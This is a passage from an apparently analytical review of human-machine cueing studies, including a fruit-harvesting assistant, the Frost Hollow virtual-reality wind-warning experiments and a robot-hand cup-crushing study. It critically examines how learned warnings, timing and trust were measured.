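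Even with a random order, only a comparison with cues at random moments could have shown whether the assistant had learned to choose good moments or merely sounded fewer cues. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) included such a comparison in an experiment with 1,096 people. Participants estimated how likely criminal defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release. In one condition, a learned rule decided after each estimate whether to show them a computer program's estimate as advice. On an accuracy scale with a maximum of 1, people scored 0.719 without advice, 0.755 with advice at random, 0.770 with advice every time, and 0.781 with the learned rule. Advice at random therefore produced more than half of the learned rule's improvement over no advice.

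The fruit study shows that the loop of teaching, cueing, harvesting and adjusting can run within a few minutes, and that one expert behaved differently with the cues. It can't show that learning when to sound a cue works better than a fixed rule, or that either assistant would help a newcomer score more points.

### What a bad harvest can mean

If the participant loses points after a cue, the assistant's estimate may have been wrong, the cue may have come too late, or the participant may have been slow to respond. Each problem needs a different correction. But the assistant learns only from the points, so in all three cases it becomes less likely to sound the cue.

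That is a poor way to correct a wrong estimate. Suppose the assistant correctly estimates that green fruit is worth 5 points but wrongly estimates that orange fruit is worth 5 too. After a loss on an orange fruit, the assistant also becomes less likely to signal green fruit, because its decision depends only on the estimated value. Its estimate for orange stays wrong until the participant uses the left hand to teach it.

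Timing raises a similar problem. Suppose a fruit's value follows a wave that peaks at 10 points and stays positive for six seconds at a time, and the participant takes two seconds to respond to a cue. The fruit is worth 5 points both one second after its value turns positive and one second before it turns negative. A cue at the earlier moment leads the participant to harvest at the peak and gain 10 points, while a cue at the later moment leads to a loss of 5.

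The assistant estimates 5 in both cases, so it can't learn to sound the cue in one and withhold it in the other. If the two cases are equally common, sounding the cue gains 2.5 points on average, and the assistant will tend to keep sounding it in both. The fruit's colour might have shown whether its value was rising or falling, but the assistant had already reduced the colour to a single number. If the participant took more than three seconds to respond, the average would be negative at every positive estimate. The assistant would then learn to stay silent, although a slower person needs earlier cues.

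The points can also lead the assistant to overestimate how useful a cue was. In daylight, the participant may already be reaching for a ripe fruit when the cue sounds, but the assistant still treats the points as evidence that the cue was useful. It can't observe what would have happened without the cue, just as it can't when it warns about a grip and no crush follows.

Credit assignment means working out which earlier action produced a result. *Multi-arm Bandits*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, describes simple bandit problems as not involving credit assignment because the reward comes immediately. Feedback in contextual bandits is also immediate. In the fruit task, however, a person has to hear the cue, interpret it and reach for the fruit before any points arrive. Pilarski and colleagues acknowledge that delays and credit assignment need further thought. They suggest that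 a more complex assistant could use information about what the participant is doing, such as hesitating or harvesting the wrong fruit, as well as gaze, head position and light level.

The assistant already had some of the information needed. It could have recorded its estimate both when it sounded the cue and when the participant harvested the fruit. If the participant lost points even though the second estimate was still positive, the estimate was probably wrong. If the estimate had turned negative by then, the delay was the more likely cause. To tell a late cue from a slow response, the assistant would also have needed to know how long the participant usually took to respond.

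### Separating the causes

Ohn-Bar, Kitani and Asakawa (2018), in *Personalized Dynamics Models for Adaptive Assistive Navigation Systems*, studied blind people following spoken directions indoors, where a slightly early or late "turn right" can send someone into the wrong corridor. Reaction times varied widely between users, so the researchers built a program that predicts how a particular person will move after an instruction, starting from models of earlier users, and uses those predictions to plan its instructions. They tested the predictions on data from real blind walkers, but tested the planning only on simulated walkers.

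In a more recent experiment, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, compared the same three kinds of condition as the fruit study, this time with 20 people and a random order. Each participant supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking the objects it detected. When the robot had trouble, an alert could prompt the participant to guide it. These are the averages for ten-minute sessions:

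| | No alerts | Fixed threshold | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts led to significantly more exploration than either alternative, and participants reported less workload. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between conditions.

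The program learned to predict separately how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after human help. When an alert went unanswered, the program's reward depended on what the robot did next. If the robot made progress by itself, the alert had been unnecessary and the program lost a point. If the robot stayed stuck, the program gained a point, so a person's failure to respond did not count against a justified alert. To check that help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without it. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

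They avoided some of the difficulties of the fruit study by training the program beforehand on simulated missions and leaving it unchanged during the sessions. Their simulation also assumed that people responded to alerts immediately, so slow responses were not a problem. A contextual bandit with access to the robot's movements and surroundings did fairly well in those simulations. With simulated expert users, the robot explored 199 square metres with the fixed threshold, 224 with the bandit and 232 with the full method. The fruit assistant may therefore have had difficulties more because it based its decision on so little information than because it used a bandit.

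Noti and Chen avoided the credit problem by training their rule on past cases with known outcomes. For each case, they could check whether the program's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's. This works when the correct answer eventually becomes known and doesn't depend on how the person responds to the advice. A fruit's value when harvested depends on that response, because the value changes while the person reaches for the fruit.

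Even when a program can tell which cue produced a result, it may be learning from the wrong result. Contextual bandits are the most common learning method in trials of health apps that adapt during use, according to *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025). One such app, HeartSteps, decides when to suggest a walk and can learn from how many steps the user takes afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that frequent prompts can burden people, make them stop noticing the prompts, or lead them to disengage. A step count after one prompt can miss these effects. A missing response may also be a sign of disengagement, so a program should not automatically treat it as neutral, according to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026).

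Immediate results can also make a useful signal look bad. In an online tutoring system described in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025), one hint led to fewer correct second attempts than a detailed explanation, but to better performance over the whole session. Similarly, a cue in the fruit task might lower the participant's score at first and raise it once they had learned what the cue meant. An assistant that learned from each harvest separately might stop sounding the cue before then.

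## Predicting a hidden hazard for a person in virtual reality

The fruit assistant learned from its partner's points, so it couldn't tell a bad cue from a slow response. That difficulty goes away if the predicted event happens regardless of what the person does. Pilarski and colleagues built such a task, the Frost Hollow, in 2022. A player stands in a forest clearing in winter, where a sunbeam warms one spot in the middle. A player who gathers enough heat there can exchange it for a point. Every so often, a cold wind sweeps the clearing and removes any heat the player is carrying. The edge is sheltered but several steps away, and nothing in view shows that the wind is coming, so the player has to leave the sun before the wind starts.

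Sheltering doesn't stop the wind, so researchers can check every warning against the gust that followed, even when the person heeded it. On the robot arm, heeding a warning prevented the event it predicted.

### One program predicts and another moves

In the first version, both partners were programs, and the clearing was a row of seven positions with the sun in the middle and shelter at each end. In the basic timing, two steps of wind followed every eight quiet steps. Each step in the sun gave half a unit of heat, and six units were worth one point.

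With these numbers, standing still earns no points, because eight quiet steps yield only four units of heat before a gust removes them. The best possible result is one point for every two gusts, or 50 points in an episode of 1,000 steps. To achieve this, the player gathers three units, shelters from a gust and returns for three more. It can then stay in place during the next gust, because it has just converted its heat into a point and has none left to lose.

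The predictor could sense only whether the wind was blowing. It tracked the time since the last gust, learned a general value function for the coming wind, and switched on a signal when the prediction passed a fixed threshold. Another version of the predictor learned a countdown to the next gust. The second program, the actor, sensed its position, its heat, the wind and the signal. It started with no information about what the signal meant and learned where to move by trial and error, with points as its only reward.

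The researchers used three kinds of timing. With fixed timing, every quiet spell had the same length. With random timing, the program running the task chose each spell's length at random, from five to ten steps. With drifting timing, each spell was up to one step longer or shorter than the one before, so the length could move far from where it started.

Actors without a predictor earned no points. The researchers also paired actors with an oracle, which had access to the time of the next gust and signalled when three steps or fewer remained. Butcher and colleagues, who report the same experiments more briefly, say that the best learned signals approached or equalled the oracle's. Pilarski and colleagues report a more qualified result. When they compared three learning rules for the actor, the pairs with an oracle did clearly better than the rest under all three timings.

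Predicting was much easier to learn than acting. Under fixed timing, the predictor came close to the ideal prediction in fewer than 500 steps, or about 50 gusts. The actor took roughly 600 episodes to approach its final score, which is more than a thousand times as long.

One predictor did not track elapsed time. It held a single running value that rose during the wind and sank afterwards, so its prediction of wind fell as the next gust approached instead of rising. With a high learning rate, this value still crossed the threshold at a useful point in each cycle, and actors did about as well with it as with the other learned signals. With a learning rate ten times lower, actors still earned about 30 points an episode under fixed timing, but almost none when the timing varied. The prediction was wrong at both learning rates, but the actor needed only a signal that changed at a consistent time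 before the wind.

A correct signal could also make an actor do worse. When the researchers changed the task so that a point required four units of heat instead of six, an actor could earn one in every quiet spell by standing in the sun and never sheltering. Under fixed timing, actors without signals learned to do this. Actors with the oracle did worse, probably because they first had to learn to ignore it.

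### Ninety trials by one of the researchers

In the human version, the participant wore a headset and walked around a real space of three metres by two. The sunny spot was 33 centimetres across, and the wind reached a metre from its centre. Earning a point took 26.7 seconds in the sun. Gusts lasted four seconds and came about every 20 seconds, with quiet spells of 12 to 22 seconds between them. To earn each point, the participant therefore had to keep their heat through at least one gust, and a fifth of a second in the wind was enough to lose all of it.

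Unlike the actor program, a person can count seconds, so the researchers made counting harder by adding bird calls at irregular moments and a background wind sound that rose and fell every seven seconds. They also hid the heat gauge until it was nearly full. The participant's left-hand controller vibrated during a gust, and the right-hand one vibrated as a cue to leave when the assistant predicted a gust.

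The only participant was a 40-year-old man who belonged to the research team and co-wrote the papers. Pandemic restrictions had prevented the team from recruiting anyone else. He completed ten sessions of nine five-minute trials, which gave ten trials for each combination of the three timings with three conditions: no assistant, or one of two assistants that represented time differently. Brenneis and colleagues published a pilot report on these 90 trials, and the longer paper by Pilarski and colleagues analyses the same data, so the agreement between the two papers is not a replication.

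The team took some care over blinding. The participant didn't see the order of the trials or the logs, and two colleagues analysed the measurements and his written notes separately. The team also varied the starting interval between trials to make the fixed and drifting timings harder to recognise. But he knew in detail how both assistants learned, and he could tell when there was no assistant because the right controller never vibrated. As an expert in how the assistants fail, he may also have found uses for a faulty cue that a newcomer would miss.

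Before each five-minute trial, the researchers erased everything the assistant had learned, so the participant repeatedly worked with an assistant that started from scratch and improved over the next few minutes. Each trial contained about 15 gusts.

### Narrow bins and widening bins

Each Frost Hollow assistant divided the time since the last gust ended into 40 bins, as the robot arm's program did with positions. It kept a prediction for each bin and started again from the first bin when the next gust ended.

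In the first representation, the bit cascade, every bin lasted half a second. In the second, the tile-coded trace, the bins widened as time passed. If t is the number of eight-millisecond steps since the last gust, the bin is given by

bin = 40 × (1 − 0.998^t)

rounded down. With this rule the first bin lasts about a tenth of a second, and the clock passes through some 28 of the 40 bins in the first five seconds, when no gust is due. The second-to-last bin lasts nearly three seconds. The last begins at about 15 seconds and continues until the clock restarts. As the quiet spells lasted 12 to 22 seconds, almost every gust began in one of those two bins.

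Both assistants had the same discount, 0.99 per step, and the same threshold, 10. With these settings, a perfect prediction would rise from about 2 at three seconds before a gust to 10 at a little under two seconds and 53 at half a second. Half-second bins can represent this rise fairly well, but a three-second bin has to use one value for all of it, although that value can change as the program keeps learning.

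The program learns the wide bin's prediction sooner because the bin can stay active through much of a gust, and the program corrects the prediction at every step. During the same gust, the bit cascade moves through eight bins, each active for only half a second, and the program has to raise their predictions one after another. The cascade's prediction before the wind arrives therefore rises slowly from gust to gust.

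Wide bins also work better when a gust comes at an unfamiliar time. In one trial with random timing, the third gust came much later than the first two. By then the bit cascade had moved into bins it had never used, where the predictions were still zero. The tile-coded trace was in a bin that had already been active around an earlier gust, so the prediction learned there still applied.

A lower threshold or somewhat wider bins would probably have made the bit cascade's cues useful sooner. The researchers chose the settings so that both assistants would give about the same notice once their predictions settled. Each trial had only 15 gusts, so much of the participant's experience came before then.

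### Fewer hits but no more points

Under fixed timing, the tile-coded assistant gave reliably useful warnings after about the second gust. The bit-cascade assistant took until about the sixth or seventh gust, nearly halfway through the trial. The variable timings made both assistants less regular, but the tile-coded one was still useful earlier and more often.

A warning counted as useful if it came at least 0.89 seconds before the gust, the time the researchers calculated that the participant needed to escape. This is probably too short. Pilarski and colleagues also give his average speed when leaving as 0.89 metres per second. At that speed, he would need 0.94 seconds to reach shelter from the edge of the sunny spot, or 1.12 seconds from its centre. The 0.89 seconds also leaves out the time he needed to notice the vibration and start moving. A stricter limit would reduce the number of useful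 warnings from both assistants and might change the difference between their totals.

The researchers compared three measures of performance across the conditions:

| Timing of gusts | Time caught in the wind | Time in the sun | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Less with either assistant than with none | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Drifting | No significant difference | Less with tile-coded trace than with bit cascade | No significant difference |
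| Random | Less with tile-coded trace than with bit cascade or none | Less with tile-coded trace than with bit cascade or none | No significant difference |

The assistants helped most clearly under fixed timing, where the wind caught the participant less with the tile-coded assistant (p = 0.015) and with the bit-cascade assistant (p = 0.043) than when he was alone. The two assistants did not differ significantly from each other. Under random timing, only the tile-coded assistant reduced his exposure to the wind, but he also spent less time gathering heat with it. These p-values describe differences between trials by one man and don't measure how much results would vary between people.

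Points are a coarse measure in such short trials. A five-minute trial at the basic timing has about 240 quiet seconds, enough for at most nine points, and walking to and from shelter uses some of that time. A modest benefit could easily go undetected in ten trials per condition. The assistants helped keep the participant out of the wind under at least some timings, but the study doesn't establish that they helped him score, which was the task he had been given.

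The human study also didn't include an oracle for comparison, so it's unclear how much even perfect warnings would have added to an expert's own counting. It didn't include a simple timer either. Under fixed timing, a device that measured one gap between gusts would have been able to vibrate two seconds before every later gust.

### Waiting, checking and gambling

When the assistant used the tile-coded trace, the participant nearly always left the sun after the cue, and under fixed timing he was doing so by the second or third gust. When it used the bit cascade, he often left before the cue, and under fixed timing he appeared to rely on his own count throughout.

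Two trials from the third session show the contrast. In one, with fixed timing and the tile-coded trace, the first useful cue came at the second gust and the cues were reliable after that. The participant left for shelter later and later, until he wasted very little time there before the wind came. In the other, with random timing and the bit cascade, the first useful cue came at the fourth gust, but the cues failed at five of the next six. The wind caught him several times. By the eleventh gust he had gone back to his own timing and was leaving well before the cue, giving up a lot of time in the sun. The trials differed in timing as well as in assistant, so the contrast can't be attributed to the bins alone.

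According to his notes, he sometimes simply waited for the vibration, because counting was tiring and having an assistant let his mind wander. In some trials he came to rely on the vibration without deciding to. He would realise, with some panic, that he had forgotten to count, and then the vibration would come and he would get out safely. He also thought he had stopped counting sooner than was wise. At times he seems to have relied on the vibration more than he trusted it, perhaps because counting was so dull.

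At other times he used the cue to check his count. If a cue came after he had already left, he could still compare it with his own estimate and with the arrival of the wind, and adjust his count for the next gust. He wrote that he "mainly used it as a checksum", a value computers use to check data for errors. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that this is why, under fixed timing, the wind caught him less with the bit cascade than with no assistant, even though he seldom waited for its cue. An assistant can apparently help even when its cue doesn't prompt the intended action.

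He also learned how long after the cue the wind usually came. If the heat gauge was almost full when the cue came, he would sometimes stay in the sun, hoping to collect the point before the gust. The logs contain 14 cases in which he collected a point between a cue and the following gust, 13 of them with the tile-coded assistant.

He wrote the notes after each session, not after each trial, and he didn't know which assistant he had been using, so most of his remarks about trust can't be matched to a particular assistant.

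### Whether early learning earned the trust

Brenneis and colleagues suggest that fast learning matters more than accuracy for developing trust, provided that later studies measure trust directly and confirm that people trust the tile-coded assistant more. If fast learning does matter more, designers may be wrong to aim for the best final predictions, because people could give up on a machine before it learns to make them.

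Three observations support the suggestion: the participant waited for the faster learner's cue, he gambled almost only with the faster learner, and he wrote that he came to trust an assistant quickly "when it learned fast". But the faster learner also gave longer lead times. Brenneis and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that the gambling measured trust, since a cue that comes just before the gust leaves no time to gamble.

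The same problem affects the waiting, and may be worse there. Suppose the participant ignores the cue and always leaves 1.5 seconds before he expects the gust. If one assistant vibrates 2.5 seconds before the gust and the other 0.8 seconds before, he will leave one second after the first assistant's cue and 0.7 seconds before the second's. He would then appear to wait for the first assistant but not the second, although he trusted neither. Pilarski and colleagues found that his departure time relative to the gust differed little in practical terms between assistants, as we would expect if he ignored the cue.

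His notes make it unlikely that he ignored the cue altogether, but the published averages don't settle whether he was waiting for it or counting. Looking at single gusts would be a better test. If he was waiting for the cue, his departures should follow it by a fairly steady delay even when it comes early or late, whereas if he was counting, they should stay tied to the rhythm of the wind.

His behaviour is also hard to treat as evidence of trust. With the tile-coded assistant he was more cautious in some conditions, spending less time in the sun, but he also took nearly all of his gambles with it. Brenneis and colleagues propose that trust let him be bold or cautious as the situation required. That may be so, but if both boldness and caution count as signs of trust, it's hard to say what behaviour would count against it.

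In other research, lead time mattered by itself. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed dashcam clips to 46 young drivers, who had to say as quickly as possible whether a hazard was on the left or the right. On average, drivers responded 77 milliseconds after the hazard appeared when beeps came half a second before it, and 289 milliseconds after when the beeps and the hazard came together. The earliest beeps reduced accuracy by about three percentage points. No machine was learning in this experiment, so the extra notice alone made the difference. Song and Wolfe also cite an earlier simulator study, by Abe and Richardson, in which warnings that came after drivers had begun to brake led to poor trust and compliance. Late cues could have had the same effect in the Frost Hollow, however quickly the assistant learned.

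The evidence that early performance especially affects trust is mixed. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), subject experts based their trust largely on their first impressions of a system, and those whose first impressions were bad stayed distrustful. Novices trusted the system too much whatever their first impression. The Frost Hollow participant was an expert, so the finding fits his remark about fast learners, but it also suggests that a newcomer might have accepted the slow learner as readily as a fast one.

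In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tested the timing of failures more directly with 40 people in a driving simulator. The automated car swerved strongly into the next lane, either near the beginning of a drive or near the end. Trust fell by 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers tracked recovery in the early-failure group and found that trust rose again once the car drove normally. This is evidence against early mistakes causing a lasting loss of trust. But the drivers had already completed two drives with automation that worked fairly well, whereas the Frost Hollow participant had no such experience at the start of a trial.

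It's also risky to infer trust from reliance. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave 80 people an aid for judging colours. Over 300 trials, the aid improved from 50 to 100 per cent correct for half the people and declined by the same amount for the other half. Trust ratings didn't differ between the groups or change significantly, but people's willingness to switch to the aid's answer tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it declined. If the Frost Hollow participant waited more for the better cue, he may simply have been following what worked.

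He had unusually good conditions for doing so, because he could tell from the wind within seconds whether each cue had been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on conversations with AI advisers, in which people relied more on better advisers only when they were told the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Learning speed may therefore matter less, or at least differently, where people rarely find out whether a signal was correct.

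The experiment also did not fairly test the other half of the suggestion, that accuracy matters less. The participant never saw the predictions and felt only a vibration that was on or off. The threshold discarded most of the detail that the narrow bins had captured. After the bit cascade caught up, its extra accuracy could help him only by making the cue start at a more consistent moment. A display that showed the prediction rising might have given him more reason to value that accuracy.

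Separating learning speed from lead time would require an experiment that varied them independently. Researchers could delay the tile-coded assistant's cues so that both assistants gave the same notice, or lower the bit cascade's threshold so that its cues came earlier. Brenneis and colleagues recommend adding an assistant trained in advance, which would show how much the learning period matters. They also propose giving people an optional, demanding second task to do while gathering heat. A person who trusts the assistant to keep time can attend to the other task, so researchers could judge trust by more than when the person leaves.

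The length of the trials matters too. The machine version ran for thousands of episodes, so a few gusts of slow learning at the start made no difference, and the bit cascade did as well as the tile-coded trace or better. For the participant, six or seven such gusts took up almost half of every trial, but they would take up only about 4 per cent of an hour of continuous use at the same pace. A person who put up with the first two minutes might then come to prefer the slower learner, but the participant couldn't find out because the researchers erased its memory every five minutes.

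## Learned and fixed warnings of a crushed cup compared

The final experiment in Parker's thesis compared a learned warning with a simple fixed one, which the Frost Hollow experiments did not do for either assistant. Sixteen people wore a robot hand and tried to move soft cups across a table without crushing them. Eight had a fixed warning (direct feedback) and eight had a learned one (predictive feedback), with the same motor-load threshold for both. The fixed warning prevented many more crushes, yet the people with the learned one tended to describe it as getting better. The thesis lists Parker's paper on the study as still in preparation for *Nature Human Behaviour*.

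### The hand, the cups and the sounds

A brace kept each participant's wrist still and held a 3D-printed robot hand beside their own. An armband picked up muscle signals from the forearm and used them to open and close the robot hand's thumb and fingers together. None of the participants had lost a limb, and all were new to this kind of control. They ranged in age from 18 to past retirement age and included a baker, a forklift operator and a professor.

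The cups were made of a flexible plastic that sprang back after being squashed, so the researchers had to decide what counted as a crush. They measured the motor's load with the hand open and then squeezing each cup as hard as it could. A crush sound played when the load was three-quarters of the way from the first level to the second. In the trial with warnings, a different sound played at the halfway point.

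Direct feedback therefore came before the crush, whereas on the robot arm it had come only on contact.

Everyone first practised for about two minutes with a cup too stiff to deform. In the first trial, they moved each of three cups 30 times without warnings, then had an interview of about ten minutes. In the second, they repeated the 90 movements with warnings, then had another interview. Ten motion-capture cameras and a head-mounted eye tracker recorded how people moved and where they looked.

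On about one movement in five, a researcher told the participant to crush the cup on purpose. This gave both the person and the program experience of crushing, and partly protected the program against the forgetting seen on the robot arm.

The thesis says the stiffest cup, which it calls "heavy", visibly deformed least but was also the "easiest to crush". Both can be true if a crush means reaching a certain motor load. Suppose the load rises evenly as the hand closes, and reaches its maximum after 4 mm of squeezing on the stiff cup and 12 mm on the soft one. The stiff cup then counts as crushed after 3 mm, when it hardly looks dented, while the soft one takes 9 mm. The hand also travels only 1 mm between warning and crush on the stiff cup, compared with 3 mm on the soft one. Parker doesn't give this explanation, but it fits how the experiment defined a crush.

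The stiff cup always came first and the soft cup last, so the program was least prepared when the wearer had the least time to react.

### Why the learned warning should come earlier

The program predicted the motor's future load from its position, speed and current load, with a discount of 0.95. This prediction adds up the load over roughly the next 20 steps, so the program had to divide it by 20, giving a weighted average of future loads, before comparing it with the threshold used for the current load. While the load is rising, this average is usually higher than the current load, so it should cross the threshold sooner.

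How much sooner the learned warning comes depends on which grips the program can tell apart. Suppose the hardest squeeze is 100 and the warning triggers at 50. Four grips in five level off at 25, and the fifth climbs to 100 and stays there. If the load rises by 5 points a step and every grip starts the same way, even a perfect prediction stays below 50 at first, because most grips are safe. Once the load goes above 25, the grip must be the dangerous kind, so the prediction jumps above 50 about five steps before the load does.

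The program started without this knowledge. It predicted no load in every situation, and each step corrected a prediction by only one per cent of its error. If the hand held its hardest squeeze and the sensor readings stayed the same, the prediction would take about 1,400 steps to reach the warning threshold. At a hypothetical 100 steps a second, that is 14 seconds of squeezing, or about five crushes of three seconds each. The first few crushes therefore came without a warning, although the researchers had told participants that the sound meant a crush was about to happen.

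Parker expected these early misses and the longer notice later on to roughly cancel out, leaving predictive feedback nearly as effective as direct feedback.

### More crushes with the learned warning

Compared with each group's own trial without warnings, direct feedback reduced crushes much more than learned, predictive feedback did. Parker even says that the learned warnings were no better than no warning at all.

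One participant's behaviour makes the fixed warning look worse than it was. Participant 118, who had direct feedback, crushed the cup several times on purpose to see when the warning came and work out which kind of feedback it was. This person had noticeably more crushes than anyone else in the direct group, but the group still had fewer crushes than the other group. However, the statistical tests that Parker describes cover gaze and timing, not crush counts, and with eight people in each group, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

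The silent start explains some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, since Parker reports that in most cases the program learned to give warnings very quickly. The averaging may also have been a problem. Suppose a wearer squeezes too hard by accident and lets go at once, so that the load rises by 10 points a step to 80 and falls back to zero at the same rate. A direct warning sounds when the load passes 50 on the way up, before the crush at 75. But the average of the coming loads includes the fall and the empty hand afterwards, so it never gets above 24, and even a perfect prediction of it would give no warning.

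Long squeezes don't have this problem, and the deliberate crushes were probably longer than the accidental ones, so the program may have been better at predicting the deliberate crushes, which needed no warning. How often this happened depends on how long the accidental crushes lasted compared with the 20 or so steps that the prediction covered. In the methods section, Parker says that the predictions, as used here, did not add "increased temporal information", which is hard to reconcile with the expectation of earlier warnings. Using the same threshold for both groups does not guarantee that the learned warning comes first, even though the comparison looks fair.

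Participants tried to stop closing the hand just before the warning would sound, rather than waiting to hear it. This also favours a fixed threshold, because the sound always plays at the same load and the wearer can learn how that grip looks and feels. Parker notes that the learned warning was inconsistent, which occasionally made the device harder to understand.

Parker and colleagues had found the opposite with the robot arm, where predictive feedback worked better than direct feedback. The two results are compatible because the conditions differed. The arm's program had finished learning before the comparison began, its direct signal came too late to prevent contact, and the people driving it were blindfolded. In the cup study, the program started untrained, the direct warning came early, and people could watch the cup.

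A designer of a real hand could avoid the silent start. In the study, the program could have learned without making a sound during the first trial, when every participant crushed cups on request. That would have defeated Parker's purpose, which was to see how people respond to a signal that changes while they use it. Because the program started untrained, the study compares a fixed warning with one that a program was still learning to give, and can't show how a trained program would have done.

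### Slower hands and earlier eyes

Researchers track gaze because it may reveal things that users don't report. Skoltech's *Eye tracking reveals which smart prosthetics feel foreign to the body* (2025) describes experiments in which people looked at a prosthetic arm less often when it gave them feedback by electrical stimulation. The researchers took this as a sign that the arm needed less attention. People using their own hands tend to look ahead to where an object is going, so Parker treated looking at the target earlier, and looking away from it earlier, as possible signs of confidence.

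The results point in several directions:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time taken by each phase of a movement | Shorter with direct feedback in every comparison |
| Share of the movement spent grasping and releasing | Smaller with predictive feedback |
| Eyes reach the cup before pick-up | Earlier with predictive feedback overall, but later for the stiff cup |
| Eyes reach the drop-off point | Earlier with predictive feedback overall, but later for the soft cup |
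| Eyes leave the drop-off point | Earlier with predictive feedback than with no warnings, for the stiff cup and for all cups together |

Parker calls the gaze differences minor, but suggests that they and the smaller shares of time show that people with predictive feedback were somewhat more confident.

The shares are weak support for that, because every phase took longer with predictive feedback, including grasping and releasing. If a grasp takes 1 second of a 5-second movement in one group and 1.1 seconds of a 6-second movement in the other, the slower group spends a smaller share of its time grasping, 18 per cent against 20, only because the rest of its movement slowed down even more.

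Slower movement could also account for some of the gaze results. If two people look at the cup as soon as they start to reach, and one lifts it after 1.5 seconds and the other after 2, the slower person will have looked at it half a second earlier relative to the lift. Parker doubts that the warnings caused the difference at pick-up, since they couldn't affect anything until the hand had closed on the cup.

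The change in when participants looked away from the drop-off point is more interesting, because only the group with predictive feedback looked away significantly earlier in its second trial than in its first. But the second trial always followed 90 practice movements, and a significant change in one group of eight but not in another doesn't show that the groups differed.

The tests between groups may also be less convincing than they look. Parker describes averaging the results "between subjects across cup movements" before comparing direct with predictive feedback. If that means averaging the eight people together and treating each movement as a data point, small differences could easily come out as statistically significant, and the tests would provide little evidence about whether another eight people would behave the same way. The same concern applies to the speed advantage of direct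 feedback.

### What people said about the warnings

Parker had expected people to become suspicious of a device that failed to give a promised warning. People with predictive feedback noticed the early failures, but they typically got over them and later said the signals had become more consistent. Participant 128 said that the warnings "took a bit to get dialled in". People with direct feedback, whose warning followed the same rule throughout, tended to keep calling it inconsistent.

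People mostly blamed their difficulties on the muscle control, as when the hand crushed a cup that the wearer was trying to put down, and few blamed the warnings. They also talked about the sounds as part of their surroundings rather than something the hand did, which is understandable because the sounds came from a computer's speakers. This may partly explain why the missed warnings didn't turn them against the device. A wearer might be less forgiving of missed warnings if the hand itself were supposed to buzz.

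Most participants believed they had the learned warning, including those who didn't. Those who did have it were more confident, while the others said they were largely guessing. Participant 114, who had direct feedback, suspected machine learning because "it fluctuated a little bit". The rule for the warning hadn't changed, but the cups differed in stiffness, so the same load dented one slightly and another deeply. The researchers didn't tell participants how stiff each cup was, and anyone judging by its shape would have heard the warning at a different point each time the cup changed. The researchers had also told participants that the warning might be machine-learned, which gave them an explanation for the variation.

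Participant 111, who also had direct feedback, was the wearer who recalled no warning without a crush. The log contained 13 warnings and 6 crushes. Under the fixed rule, the load had to pass the warning level before a crush, so seven warnings had no crush after them. Some may have been repeats, if the load dipped and rose again within one grip. The others came during grips that stopped in time, and Participant 111 had apparently forgotten them.

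Parker suggests that trouble controlling the hand had made this person view everything else more negatively. Participant 117, who also had direct feedback, thought the hand's speed had changed when the warnings were added, though the speed settings were the same. Parker attributes this to the sound drawing the participant's attention and altering their sense of time.

Practice doesn't necessarily correct such errors. In *Projecting the New Body* (2026), I-Chieh Lee and colleagues at NC State compared the actual and perceived movements of people learning to walk with a robotic leg. Over several days of training, both came closer to a normal gait, but NC State reports that a gap between them remained. In later sessions, people overestimated how well they were moving, which the researchers think might limit further improvement.

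### Whether a good impression counts

The University of Alberta, where Parker did the work, put the result more strongly than the thesis does. Its *Can you really collaborate with a robot?* (2024) says the learned warning did a worse job but "the users liked it better". No participant used both kinds of warning, so none could say which they preferred. Parker writes in the thesis that little in the findings suggests people felt more positive towards the device with predictive feedback, apart from "a sense of positivity" when they discussed how the signals improved.

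He thinks this matters because people abandon devices that disappoint them. If wearers can see a device improving, they may put up with its early mistakes long enough to benefit from it. He told the University of Alberta that participants "focused on its growth" and were more invested in the system as a result. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and the study counts against the simple fear that a few missed warnings will ruin a user's opinion of a device.

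The interviews provide little further evidence. The researchers asked whether the sounds had made sense over time and whether one had been more consistent than the other, so some of the comments about improvement were answers to questions about change. Participant 129 found the learned warnings confusing and then overbearing. This participant expressed appreciation for the adaptation only after the interviewer had revealed that the warnings were adaptive and suggested that answer. Parker acknowledges that this was somewhat leading. One researcher, who already knew the performance results, coded all the interviews. However, the direct group answered the same questions without describing a similar improvement, so the difference between the groups probably isn't due only to the interview.

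Even so, the study better supports the plainer reading that people's impressions were a poor guide to how reliable the warnings were. People thought a fixed rule was fluctuating, and one remembered a string of successful warnings as failures. Others said their warning was improving when it hardly reduced how often they crushed the cup. Some of them were right, since the program did learn. But noticing that a signal has improved is different from knowing that it is good enough to act on, and a designer could not have learned from their accounts that the simple beep worked better.

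Parker writes that people would lose interest over a longer period unless the learned warnings came to prevent at least as many crushes as direct feedback. All the participants had positive views of technology, and the device was a novelty they would take off the same day. Someone who had to use the hand every day might care less about watching it learn.

He also raises the possibility that any change over time gives people the impression of improvement. Giving a third group a fixed warning that stays silent for the first few crushes could test this. If they also described the warning as getting better, learning would not be needed to explain the impression. Answering the performance question may not require new participants. The researchers recorded both the load and the prediction on every grip, so for the people with predictive feedback they could calculate when the fixed warning would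 have sounded on the same squeeze. Comparing the two times for each cup would show whether the learned warning ever began to sound before the fixed one.

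## Interfaces that learn what a signal means to each user

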